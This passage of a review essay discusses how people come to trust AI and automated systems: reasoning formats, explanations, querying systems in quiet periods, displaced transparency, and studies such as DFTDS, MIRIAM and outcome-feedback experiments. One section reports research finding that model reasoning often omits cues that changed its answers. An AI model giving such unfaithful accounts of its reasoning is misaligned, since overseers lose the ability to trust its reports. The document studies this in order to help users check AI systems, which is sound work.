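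The format of the reasoning may also affect how well people spot errors in it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning that GPT-5 had generated in six formats, some of it with a single planted error. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the versions without one. When the reasoning began with a plan and then carried it out, those figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. The format with the plan was still the most popular.

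The two formats were almost equally popular, at 13 people to 11, so the study doesn't show that people prefer the worse one. The difference in finding errors was much larger, although each person checked only one example of each format. The researchers also asked people to look for mistakes. An ordinary reader may not look for them, especially if checking seems like more effort than it's worth, as in the earlier maze experiments.

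### Explanations that point to evidence

Some experiments report that written explanations improve decisions considerably. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. But if the explanations mostly pointed to the right answer, people could have improved this much just by copying that answer. A more useful experiment would record what people thought before they saw the AI's answer and include cases where the AI is wrong.

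In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with a choice of 16 AI agents. For the questions that tested how teams used advice, the players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and decided on a final answer. Over 1,440 such decisions, the teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. Choosing the better agent every time would have scored 77.6%.

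Explanations that cited specific clues from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%, meaning teams gave up wrong answers more often. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can work out that the answer is element 7, nitrogen, and ignore both confidence scores.

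The 12% figure doesn't show that citing clues caused the improvement. The agents wrote their own explanations, and explanations that cited clues may have come with more accurate answers or easier questions. There was no comparison group without explanations. When teams revised an answer and had a real choice to make, they mostly followed the two agents' agreement (about 55% of cases) or their own knowledge (about 34%). They relied on an explanation in only 4.4% of cases. Players also tended to choose explanations containing quotation marks, but these were a weak guide to whether the answer was right, so a quotation helps only if someone checks that it supports the conclusion.

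Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made that kind of checking easy. They asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. The AI was wrong about four of them. Everyone saw the verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two boxes they could open to see the documents it had used. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third read a restatement of the verdict and percentage instead of an explanation. For each claim, people chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

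| Group | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between the groups were not significant. All three used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, and people said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading, as people without them were more likely to open all the evidence (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups). The explanations may have saved effort, but they didn't measurably improve the decisions.

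Because everyone could open the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. It does suggest that people are more likely to open sources when doing so is convenient. Of the 208 people, 205 opened at least one document, while in an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, people who received links to sources clicked on at least one only 22% to 28% of the time. But having documents isn't enough to make people judge them well. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

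### What a user can infer

A model's reasoning is more informative when it mentions a suspicious influence than when it doesn't. Suppose a cue changes 30 of a model's 100 answers, and the reasoning mentions the cue only when it has had an effect. At the average rate in Young's study, about 70%, the reasoning would mention the cue in 21 cases. The cue would also have changed nine of the 79 answers that didn't mention it, or 11%. At the 25% rate that Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that share would be about 24%, only slightly below the 30% a user would have assumed without reading the reasoning.

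Users who suspect a particular influence can run their own small cue test. For example, a manager who asks a model to rank job applicants might worry that a note in the file, saying that the director likes one of them, is affecting the ranking. The manager can run the ranking several times with and without the note and compare the results. That comparison is much better evidence than the model's statement that it ignored the note.

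A user who only wants to know whether an answer is right can often do without a faithful explanation, as people did in the maze experiments. The user still has to check the calculations, open the sources and look for relevant facts that the explanation omits. If an explanation contains nothing the user can check, its length and confident tone are no reason to accept the answer.

A model's predictions about its own behaviour need to be tested. An operator might ask a model that controls a machine what it would do if a sensor failed. The reply is generated text too, and however sensible it sounds, the operator can't confirm it by checking its logic or looking up a source. The operator has to simulate the failure and see what the system does.

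## How is querying a system during quiet periods meant to build trust?

Questions asked in a quiet period, when the system or its operator has little to do, are meant to improve the operator's mental model of the system without taking much time from other work. An operator who has used that time to learn how a drone picks its routes should be able to tell, when things get busy, whether a sudden turn is normal. The questions may also reveal weaknesses in the system that are reasons to trust it less.

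### Too busy to ask

Organisations often automate a job because the people who do it are overloaded. Reading an explanation takes attention away from their other work, so a system that explained every action as it happened would use up much of the time it was supposed to save.

People have the least time to question a system when something goes wrong. A pilot who faces several alarms at once, for example, can't stop to ask each system for its reasons. In an aircraft, the failure of one system can trigger warnings about others that depend on it. Ovenden and Starr describe this problem in *The Human-Electronic Crew* (Taylor and Reising, 1995), the proceedings of a workshop on trust between aircrew and computers. They note that the number of warnings rose from 188 on the Boeing 707 to 455 on the Boeing 747.

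Operators can't always question a system when they need to. An enemy may jam the radio link to a drone, and a question sent to a rover on Mars takes about 3 to 22 minutes to arrive.

In *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee of the US National Academies judged that people making decisions under time pressure will rely mainly on displays of what the system is doing now, while explanations will mainly improve their mental models for later occasions. If the committee is right, even an accurate explanation is badly timed if it arrives during an emergency.

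### A naval expert system

The idea of using quiet periods to get round this problem is at least 30 years old. The earliest explicit statement of it found so far is in Simpson and Brander's paper on a naval expert system called DFTDS, also in Taylor and Reising's volume. The system combined sensor data and proposed what each nearby ship or aircraft was and whether it was hostile. Simpson and Brander suggested that operators might question it during "periods of low activity" or training exercises, and so come to trust it in urgent situations that left no time for questions. The system's designers had expected its explanation facility to be useful in the same way.

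Operators used DFTDS in two trials, in June 1992 and February 1993, and filled in questionnaires after each.

| Operators' answers | After the first trial | After the second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the system | 50% | 40% |
| Didn't know whether they trusted it | 25% | 40% |
| Thought they knew how accurate it was | 50% | 90% |
| Were unsure whether it was predictable | 75% | 80% |

With experience, most operators came to think they knew how often the system was right, but they still couldn't tell when it would be wrong. In Lee and See's terms, their trust may have been at about the right level but lacked resolution. Querying the system in quiet periods is meant to help with this, because someone who knows why a system makes mistakes is more likely to anticipate them. One operator said he trusted DFTDS as long as he knew why it was wrong.

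However, software logs and video recordings showed that the operators rarely opened the explanations, although 90% of them said after the second trial that they used them often or very often. The system offered eight types of explanation on separate pages, and operators complained that the lower pages took a long time to reach. The content suited the system's developers better than its users, and 38% of those who answered said that it left out information they needed. During the recorded periods, nobody opened the page that showed how uncertain the system was. Some operators apparently felt that an answer was wrong and weren't interested in the reason.

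The operators asked too few questions for the trials to show whether asking in quiet periods builds trust. Simpson and Brander also didn't compare quiet times with busy ones. Their samples were probably tiny, since every percentage from the first trial is a multiple of 25, which would fit as few as four people. Judging by the logs, an explanation facility and some spare time don't seem to be enough to get operators to ask questions. They also need answers written for them, and probably a reason to look for those answers.

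### Moving the explanation to another time

In 2018 Christopher Miller, who studies how people work with automation, proposed a more general approach called displaced transparency, which gives operators information when they have time to absorb it. Before an action, they can learn about the system through training and planning, which may happen minutes or years ahead. Afterwards, the system can explain what it did in a debriefing.

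Miller borrowed the idea from human teams. Some very good teams talk less during a task than poorer ones because their members have trained, planned and reviewed their work together and already know what to expect from each other. Similarly, a manager who sends an employee to negotiate a contract can't sit in on every conversation, so they agree beforehand on what the employee may offer and when to walk away.

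Miller's main example is a reconnaissance mission that a supervisor and an uncrewed aircraft plan together. The aircraft will spend the first hour flying to the search area (ingress) and the second hour searching. They agree in advance that at 2:00 the aircraft will monitor a target for an hour if it has found one, and otherwise fly to an exit point. The table follows one version of the mission in which the supervisor receives only two short reports.

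| Time | Latest report | What the aircraft is doing | Why | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:45 | None | Flying to the search area | To start the search | It will begin searching at 1:00 |
| 1:30 | "Target found" | Searching | To cover the area it was given | It will start monitoring the target at 2:00 |
| 2:10 | "Monitoring" | Monitoring the target | It found a target during the search | It will stop monitoring at about 3:00 |

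The supervisor works out almost everything in the last three columns from the plan and a clock. These columns correspond to the three levels of the SAT model, and a supervisor who had never seen the plan would need a message about each. The plan also makes reports shorter. At 2:00 it leaves only two possibilities, so a yes or no is enough for the supervisor to know what the aircraft will do for the next hour.

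Knowing the plan helps a supervisor even when the plan fails. Suppose a fuel leak means that the aircraft can't stay to monitor the target. The supervisor already knows roughly where the aircraft is, how far it has to fly home and that it has found something, so a report of the leak is enough to work out that it will have to give up monitoring. Similarly, a supervisor who hears of a strong headwind can estimate the delay without asking for a new schedule.

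All of these inferences depend on the aircraft still following the plan, or on the supervisor being told when it isn't. At 0:45 the supervisor has heard nothing, which would be true whether the mission was going well or the aircraft had crashed. Silence is reassuring only if the aircraft could have reported a problem. Displaced transparency can reduce the number of messages an operator needs during a mission, but some information, such as the remaining fuel, still has to arrive in real time.

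An explanation after a mission can help the supervisor predict how the system will behave on the next one. For example, a debriefing might reveal that an aircraft's software gives a lot of weight to finishing quickly. The next time its sensors pick up something ambiguous, the supervisor can expect the aircraft to leave rather than stay and look. Full Spectrum Command, a military training game from the early 2000s, offered this kind of debriefing. During the review after a battle, players could click on any simulated soldier under their command and ask about the platoon's behaviour.

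Debriefings can also mislead. Miller warns that a group that reviews its work together may settle on a shared way of explaining events that leaves out inconvenient facts, or gradually come to treat dangerous shortcuts as normal. He also leaves open how much planning is worthwhile, since some of the time spent on a detailed plan is wasted if the mission soon departs from it.

Miller wrote about planning and debriefing rather than spare moments on duty. But operators also have attention to spare during a slow hour in the middle of a shift, and they can choose the questions themselves, which a briefing may not allow.

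### Explaining only the difference

A system could easily fill a quiet period with information the operator already has. In 2017, Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues offered a way to avoid this. They criticised machines that explain a plan entirely in their own terms, which they called "soliloquy", and argued that an explanation should bring the machine's and the person's models of the task into agreement, which they called "model reconciliation". Miller used this work to explain why displaced transparency should be effective.

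Suppose a person sends a robot to fetch a first-aid kit. The person believes there is one in Room 2, 20 metres down the corridor, and another in Room 5, 60 metres away. The robot has data showing that somebody has taken the kit from Room 2, so it drives past that room. This is the best choice under the robot's model but looks like a mistake under the person's. To explain the choice, the robot only needs to report that the nearer kit is gone. It doesn't need to describe its map or how it finds the shortest route, because the person's model already matches its own on those points.

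Let *R* be the robot's model of the task, *H* the person's model and *p* the best plan under *R*. If *p* is also best under *H*, the person would have chosen the same plan and needs no explanation. If it isn't, the shortest explanation is the smallest set of corrections to *H* that makes *p* best under the corrected model too. In the example, *H* and *R* might also differ on the colour of the walls or the contents of Room 9, but the robot can leave these differences out because they don't affect which plan is best.

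In this account, an operator's question can also show where the operator and the system disagree. Under the plan, the reconnaissance aircraft stays only if there is a target. If its supervisor asks, "Why are you monitoring?", the question shows that the supervisor doesn't know about the target, so the reply can be a few words long.

People usually ask for an explanation only when something surprises them. If the person and the robot have different models that happen to lead to the same action, nobody notices the difference until it leads to different actions, possibly in an emergency. For instance, a supervisor might believe that the aircraft will return home if it loses its radio link, when it will actually continue the mission. As long as the link holds, the aircraft's behavior won't correct this belief. The best argument for questioning a system in quiet periods is that it can reveal such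 disagreements while they are still harmless.

Operators are in a better position than a machine to notice when an answer doesn't match their expectations, because they know much more about those expectations. A machine can pick out the one fact its operator is missing only if it has information about what the operator believes. The researchers largely avoided this problem by using simulated people whose models a computer could read.

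### Treating trust as something to test

In 2013, the psychologist Robert Hoffman and colleagues proposed that operators should look for a machine's limits themselves, which they called "active exploration for trusting". The operator forms a hypothesis about when the machine deserves trust, then tests that hypothesis by probing the machine.

A useful hypothesis is narrower than "this drone is reliable". For example, the operator of the blood-delivery drone might suspect that its route planner is reliable except when the wind changes quickly. The operator can then compare its plans for days with steady and changeable wind, or ask how it would respond to a sudden gust. This should lead the operator to trust a particular function under particular conditions, which Lee and See call specificity.

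Hoffman and colleagues also argued that operators should be able to keep experimenting with a machine while it is in use. Organisations commonly treat learning about a machine as finished once they have tested it and trained people to use it. But real work brings conditions that the tests left out, and a software update may change how the machine responds to familiar ones. If operators can experiment only during training, their mental models of the machine will slowly go out of date.

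Experiments on a working system carry risks. For example, it would be unsafe to switch off an aircraft's radio over a city to see how the aircraft responds. Asking the system what it would do is usually safer than creating the situation, and a simulator is safer than a live test. This is one reason to do much of the exploring in conversation, although an answer is weaker evidence than observed behaviour.

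Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a professor of genomics, make a similar case for AI in general in an article for Warwick Business School. They point out that people can't inspect one another's brains, and say that people often invent plausible reasons for their actions, without meaning to deceive, because they have no access to the real causes. Chater and Myers argue that people still manage to trust each other because they challenge these reasons, look for contradictions and see whether a person's account stays the same over time. They recommend treating AI systems the same way for as long as people use them, rather than only in safety tests before release.

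The comparison is helpful but incomplete, as Chater and Myers acknowledge. People share a biology and much of their experience, so one person's reasons give another some idea of what to expect. A machine's reasons are less informative, at least until someone has compared them with what the machine does. Chater and Myers offer an argument and report no experiment.

### What to ask

When there is no live case, an operator can still ask the system about past events or hypothetical future ones. Five kinds of question are especially useful, and the table applies them to the drone that carries blood to rural clinics.

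| Kind of question | Example | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | Why did you take the valley route yesterday? | The factors behind an actual decision |
| Why not? | Why didn't you wait for the wind to drop? | A rule or limit that excludes an option the operator expected |
| What if? | What would you do if the wind forecast stopped updating? | Behaviour in a situation that hasn't happened yet |
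| What would change your mind? | How weak would the headwind have to be for you to fly over the ridge? | The point at which one decision gives way to another |
| What can't you do? | In what conditions should nobody send you out? | Limits on where the drone deserves trust |

Designers have recognised some of these kinds for decades. For MYCIN, Scott and colleagues wanted an explanation facility that could show doctors how the program had used a piece of information, or why it had not. They aimed for it to cover every relevant aspect of the program's knowledge.

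Different questions may affect trust differently. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018), a paper about a system for questioning underwater vehicles, cites a 2009 experiment by Brian Lim and colleagues in which answers to "why" questions increased both understanding and trust, while answers to "why not" questions increased only understanding. Answers to "why not" questions may still be useful, because they often describe something the system can't do or isn't allowed to do, and knowing about a restriction can make the system easier to predict without making it more impressive.

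Asking a system what would change its decision is often better than asking why it made it, because the answer is easier to use. If an operator learns only that a drone's planner chose the valley route because of a headwind, they still don't know which route it will choose tomorrow if the wind is slightly weaker. If they learn that the planner switches routes when the headwind reaches 30 kilometres per hour, they can predict the route from the forecast. They can also easily check this answer against flight records by looking at which way the drone went on days when the wind was just above or just below that speed.

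Chater and Myers also suggest questions that span a conversation. An operator can ask for the same information in different words, or point out that today's answer contradicts yesterday's and ask which is right. A contradiction shows that at least one answer was wrong or that something has changed. Consistent answers are less informative, since a system can repeat the same mistake.

### Predict, then ask

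Operators will learn more from the answers if they commit themselves to a prediction first. A sensible answer can seem obvious once someone has read it, which makes it easy to believe that one knew it all along. A written prediction makes the difference between the operator's model and the system's visible, and so does part of the work that model reconciliation would otherwise require of the machine. A quiet-period session could go as follows:

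1. **Predict.** Pick a situation that would matter if it happened. Write down what the system would do in it and why.
2. **Ask.** Put the question to the system without hinting at the expected answer.
3. **Compare.** Check the reason as well as the action. If the system would do what the operator expected for a different reason, the two may part company in the next case.
4. **Record surprises.** Note what the operator had wrong, and test the system's answer against a flight log or in a simulator where possible.
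5. **Repeat.** Ask about a similar situation to see whether the corrected model now gives the right prediction.

Suppose the drone's operator asks the system what will happen if the wind forecast stops updating, and predicts that the drone will stay on the ground. The system replies that the drone will keep flying, using the last forecast it received, until that forecast is six hours old. Surprised, the operator tests this in the simulator, where the drone does take off with a five-hour-old forecast. The operator then predicts that it will not take off with a seven-hour-old one, and it doesn't.

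The operator now knows that if the forecast feed fails on a day of changeable weather, someone should watch the drone closely or ground it well before the six hours are up. The operator trusts the drone a little less than before in these conditions, and perhaps more on other days, because its answers about its own limits were accurate.

A record of predictions also shows whether the operator is learning. An operator who correctly predicts nine of 20 answers in the first month and 16 of 20 in the third probably has a better mental model of the system. The questions have to be new each time and about equally hard, or the higher score could come from memory or easier questions. The four wrong predictions in the third month deserve more attention than the score, especially if they all concern the same part of the system.

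Predicting first is a kind of cognitive forcing, but in a quiet period the delay does little harm.

### Questioning an underwater vehicle

MIRIAM is a chat interface that lets operators query autonomous underwater vehicles. Researchers at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh built it with the company SeeByte, to run beside SeeByte's map of a mission. Underwater communication is slow and unreliable, and nobody can see the vehicle, so operators often have little idea why it is doing something odd.

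The explanations come from a human expert who watched recordings of missions and described aloud why the vehicles were behaving as they did. The researchers turned these comments into a decision tree, a branching diagram that connects each action with its possible reasons. When an operator asks a "why" question, MIRIAM compares the tree with the state and history of the mission and lists the reasons that fit, each with a confidence level of high (above 80%), medium (40% to 80%) or low (below 40%).

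In one example, an operator asks why a vehicle is spiralling upwards. MIRIAM gives two possible reasons, both with medium confidence. The vehicle may be coming up to fix its position by GPS, which doesn't work underwater, or it may be moving to a safe depth. When the operator asks again later, MIRIAM has more data and replies with high confidence that the vehicle is fixing its position. In another example, the operator asks why a vehicle is *not* fixing its position and learns that it isn't allowed to do so on its way to its next destination. Because this answer states a rule, the operator can also apply it on later missions.

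Chiyah Garcia and colleagues see it as an advantage that this method works with any kind of vehicle software, including software too complex to read. It can do so because it doesn't examine the software's code. MIRIAM's answers instead describe what an expert thinks a vehicle does in such circumstances, so they are faithful only where the expert is right. An operator who shares the expert's misconceptions could question the system for hours without discovering them.

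In *Explainable Autonomy* (2018), the same team tested which form of explanation worked best. The 21 participants all worked on software for underwater vehicles and already rated their understanding of these vehicles at more than six out of seven. Each watched three videos of missions in which someone else questioned MIRIAM. One group of seven saw every possible reason in detail, another saw only the most likely reason in detail, and a third saw every possible reason in brief. After each video, participants rated whether the explanations had helped them understand how the vehicles worked and what they were doing.

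| Explanations | Helped understand how vehicles work (1 to 7) | Helped understand what they were doing (1 to 7) | Trust at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons, in detail | 5.05 | 5.57 | 76.7% |
| One reason, in detail | 4.81 | 5.19 | 68.4% |
| All reasons, in brief | 5.57 | 6.14 | 72.0% |

Brief explanations that gave every reason scored significantly higher on both questions about understanding. A likely reason is that experts don't need the details. In an earlier study by Kulesza and colleagues, ordinary users of a program that recommended songs seemed to do best with explanations that were both complete and detailed. Trust did not differ significantly between MIRIAM's three groups, and the group with the highest average trust did not report the best understanding.

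The risk of giving just one reason was clearest in a video in which the most likely reason changed between the first answer and the second. MIRIAM seemed to switch explanations to people who had seen only one reason, while the others had known about the alternative from the start. The one-reason group's ratings for understanding what the vehicle was doing suffered most. However, its ratings for understanding how the vehicles worked rose over the three videos and finished higher than any other group's. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that giving one reason at a time might be suitable when there is less urgency. It could therefore be reasonable in quiet periods, when an operator has time to ask follow-up questions, but the evidence is a trend among seven people.

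The study has other limits as evidence about questioning. Participants watched questions being asked instead of asking their own, so they couldn't pursue their own doubts. No group went without explanations, so the study can't show whether MIRIAM increased trust or understanding. The researchers asked people whether they understood the vehicles better but didn't test whether they could predict what one would do next. The analysis also seems to pool each person's ratings from all three videos, which would make the differences look more certain than a sample of 21 people can justify.

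### Robots that describe their journeys

Manuela Veloso's group at Carnegie Mellon University worked on explanations that robots give after they act. Its CoBots are wheeled robots that carry objects and guide visitors around a multi-storey building. By November 2016 they had travelled more than 1,000 kilometres, mostly out of their makers' sight. In *Complex AI Systems Explain Their Actions*, Marquart (2016) reports that the researchers began to wonder what happened on these journeys and why the robots took the routes they did.

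A CoBot works with numbers, such as its distance from a wall or the speed of its motors. The researchers wanted it to record these during a journey and turn them into sentences afterwards. One record can produce many accounts, so the researchers defined a "verbalization space", in which accounts vary in detail, specificity and how much of the route they cover. A visitor may only want to know how long it takes to get between two offices, while a developer may want the whole journey with battery levels. If someone asks for more detail, the robot selects a more detailed point in the space and describes the journey again.

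This would suit an operator with time to spare, who could start with a summary and ask more about anything unexpected. It also avoids one problem with DFTDS, whose operators had to work down through a hierarchy of pages to reach the details. Veloso hoped that such conversations would make robots easier to trust, and also planned to let people correct the robots, such as by telling one to come back a different way next time. But Marquart's article describes work in progress and gives no measurements of trust. Describing a route also doesn't explain why the robot chose it, and Marquart says only that the robots would "hopefully" be able to give the reasons too.

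MIRIAM's published examples cover a vehicle's current mission, and the CoBots' accounts cover journeys they have finished. An operator who wants to prepare for an emergency also needs answers to "what if" questions. A system that plans its actions can answer these by running its planner on an imagined situation, such as a blocked corridor or a failed sensor, and reporting the resulting plan. This predicts the machine's behaviour much better than a language model's guess would, provided the imagined situation includes everything that would affect the planner in the real one.

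## What evidence is there that getting to know a system beforehand helps?

When Christopher Miller proposed displaced transparency in 2018, he listed four testable predictions but had not yet tested any. The evidence that getting to know a system beforehand helps is still mostly indirect, and none of the studies described here isolates the effect of questioning a system in quiet periods.

Miller predicted that:

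1. Once operators and a system share a model of the task, operators need less time, effort and communication to stay equally well informed.
2. Moving explanations to before or after a task leaves operators better informed and less busy during it, even when communications are restricted.
3. Operators who have brought their model into line with the system's beforehand make more accurate inferences about it, with few or no messages, even in situations nobody expected.
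4. Debriefings after one mission make operators better at predicting the system on later ones, again including unexpected situations.

The last two matter most for emergencies, which are often unexpected. None of the four implies that trust will rise, so researchers would have to measure trust separately.

A test need not be expensive, and Miller suggested using the robot that fetches a first-aid kit. An experimenter could give people a false belief about where the kits are, correct it for half of them before the task, and see which half needs fewer messages to understand the robot's route. But Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* that earlier work had shown benefits from transparency during a task but had not evaluated its effects at other times or over repeated missions.

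When an operator questions a system in a quiet period, the partner is a machine, the learning happens outside the busy moments, and the operator chooses the questions. No existing kind of evidence has all three features.

| Evidence | Partner is a machine | Learning comes before or between tasks | Person chooses the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debriefings of people | No | Yes | Partly |
| Outcome feedback on an AI's advice | Yes | Yes, after each decision | No |
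| Information about a system before use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conversational explanation assistants | Yes | No, during each decision | Yes |

### Debriefings without machines

The largest effect comes from research on people's own work and teamwork. Miller cites a 2013 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, which covered 46 samples and 2,136 people. Debriefings improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations compared with control groups, or "approximately 25%". The 25% probably refers to a gain in percentile rank, not to scores being 25% higher. An effect of 0.67 puts the average debriefed person ahead of about 75% of the control group, compared with 50% if debriefings did nothing.

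That is a large effect, but it may not carry over to machines, for several reasons. In a debriefing, everyone can correct their own mistakes. A pilot who learns that they turned too early can turn later next time, and the team improves even if nobody understands their teammates any better. A machine usually behaves the same way after a debriefing unless a developer changes it, so the operator has to do all the adapting.

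People who explain themselves may also feel bound by what they said. An officer who tells colleagues that she turns back when fuel falls below 20% has a reason to do so on the next mission, if only to avoid looking unreliable. A machine's explanation has no such influence on its later behaviour. It helps people predict what the machine will do only if it accurately describes rules the machine will still follow.

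Unlike people, machines can keep an exact record. A supervisor could review a decision with an aircraft's software using the data the aircraft had at the time, whereas two people would have to rely partly on memory. It is not known whether operators learn more from such a record than from a colleague's account. In the Michigan driving experiment, explanations after the event did little to increase trust, but debriefings are supposed to improve prediction rather than trust.

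### Finding out who was right

Outcome feedback, which tells people the right answer after each decision, is closer to the proposal of querying systems in quiet periods because it lets people learn about a machine. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most experiments give people no chance to learn when to rely on an AI. They coded the design of each experiment in the 74 papers from Vaccaro's original meta-analysis. Participants typically had a single session with no practice and made a median of 30 decisions. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with outcome feedback, and only three of those 10 examined how people's use of the AI changed over time.

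Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without feedback. In the table, a positive number means people with an AI did better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The numbers are in standard deviations, and the ranges are 95% credible intervals.

| Studies | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
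| Those with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

When people received explanations but no feedback on the right answers, they and the AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. When people received both, the pair tended to do better than the better partner alone, although the interval for this result includes zero. The two results differ by 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In studies without explanations, there was no evidence that feedback made a difference.

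Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful only when people can use feedback to check how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, because someone who sees income in the explanation every time a program wrongly approves a loan can learn to be careful when the explanation includes income. Without feedback, the same person can't tell which reasonable explanations came with mistakes.

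But ten papers are very few, and none of them varied feedback experimentally. Researchers who give feedback may also tend to choose tasks that people do better than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI work best together on such tasks, so the choice of task alone could make the combination look good.

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, assigned feedback at random. Across two experiments, 1,511 participants read about couples from a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. Some also saw a chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple. Some learned the couple's actual decision after each revised prediction. The AI was about 79% accurate,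 better on average than the participants.

The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − AI's estimate)

If a participant first says 40%, the AI says 80% and the participant changes to 60%, the weight is 0.5. A final estimate of 80% would give 1, and 90% would give 1.25 because the participant moved past the AI's estimate. A final estimate of 30% would give −0.25 because the participant moved away from it.

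Feedback increased the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts increased it by about 0.09 to 0.15, and only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant. Ahn and colleagues conclude that feedback is the more reliable way to raise trust, which agrees with Muir and Moray's finding that operators trust machines that seem competent. However, the estimates for the charts were all positive, so a small effect is possible.

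More reliance did not bring a matching gain in accuracy. Feedback reduced people's errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, where the change was not significant. The charts had no significant effect on errors in either experiment. One reason is that feedback made people's reactions more extreme. They went further than the AI in 21% of cases with feedback and 8% without it, and moved away from the AI's estimate in 7% of cases with feedback and 3% without it. Moving away from the estimate made people less accurate, but going a little further than the AI did not necessarily do so, because accuracy kept improving until the weight on the AI's estimate reached about 2.

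People also overreacted to single cases. If following the AI had made an estimate worse, they relied on it less for the next couple of estimates and made larger errors. This is a problem for anyone who learns about a system one outcome at a time, because even a very good system will sometimes be wrong when the person was right. An operator who used a quiet hour to go through 50 past cases might put less weight on the latest one, though these experiments didn't test that.

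The two studies differ on whether explanations make feedback more useful. In Berger's re-analysis, feedback helped mainly when people also had explanations. In Ahn's study, participants who had both gained nothing extra in trust or accuracy. Ahn's study is the better test of cause and effect, but it was short. Only ten couples counted towards the results, and an AI that is 79% accurate makes about two mistakes in ten, which is probably too few for people to learn which explanations are warning signs. A longer experiment with the same design could settle the question.

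Berger's result is a reason for people who query a system in quiet periods to check its answers against its records, because otherwise they get explanations but no feedback.

### Learning the limits first

Designers can also tell people about a system before they start using it. The closest evidence comes from cars that drive themselves for part of a journey. In *The More You Know*, Kraus et al. (2019) found that drivers' trust fell when the car malfunctioned or asked them to take over, and recovered as it drove on without errors. Giving drivers transparent information beforehand prevented this temporary fall. This is a partial exception to Barber's statement that researchers had not evaluated transparency outside the task.

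Whether steadier trust is better depends on why it is steady. If drivers already knew that the car couldn't handle roadworks, they would learn nothing new when it failed at some, and they would be right to trust it as much as before. But trust would also stay steady if the briefing made drivers dismiss an unexpected fault. To tell which is happening, researchers would need to compare drivers' trust after malfunctions that the briefing covered with their trust after ones it didn't.

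What people are told about a system beforehand seems to matter. Kraus et al. recommend that tutorials cover a system's potential limitations. Rosenthal and Carter's explanation described what to expect from a working robot but not how it might go wrong, and the people who heard it were the most likely to call the robot's errors a malfunction.

Other research suggests that knowing an AI's weaknesses changes what people do as well as how they feel. Chiang and Yin found in 2022 that a tutorial revealing an AI's limitations reduced over-reliance among people without special training. Rieger and colleagues found in 2025 that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved how well people and the AI performed together in a dynamic control task. These results support the part of the proposal in which operators look for a system's limits before they depend on it. In both studies, though, the researchers already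 knew the weaknesses and chose which to teach, while an operator querying the system in a quiet period would have to find them.

Planning a mission in advance is another way to learn what a system will do. *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*, by Aldridge, Errico and colleagues, describes a 2025 pilot study at the US Military Academy in which 22 people moved four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation. Each person used two methods. In one, they placed a separate waypoint for each robot at each of three lines on the map, planning one line at a time. In the other, they placed one waypoint per line for the whole team before the mission started, and the robots kept the formation themselves. Every 30 seconds, a researcher asked a yes-or-no question to test how well participants were following the situation.

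| Measure | Robots directed one by one | Team mission planned in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Formation score, out of 12 | 9.45 | 12 |
| Situation questions answered correctly | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Time taken | 4.05 minutes | 4.32 minutes |
| Workload score | 14.2 | 12.5 |

People who planned in advance were better informed during the mission, as Miller would predict. But they also had far less to do, because they placed three waypoints instead of twelve and the robots held a perfect formation without help. The two methods also used different software. Any of these differences could explain the result. Some of the questions, such as whether there was a body of water on the map, could be answered without understanding how the robots make decisions.

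The software in this study is part of a set of tools meant to cover everything from planning to after-action review (a military debriefing). The pilot tested only planning and execution, so it provides no evidence about whether reviewing a mission with a machine helps on the next one.

### Asking the questions

Studies of conversational explanation assistants, which let people question an AI about its decisions, come closest to testing the effect of questioning itself. In the most informative experiment, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants gave a first answer, saw advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and then gave a final answer, but they never had to predict the AI's behaviour.

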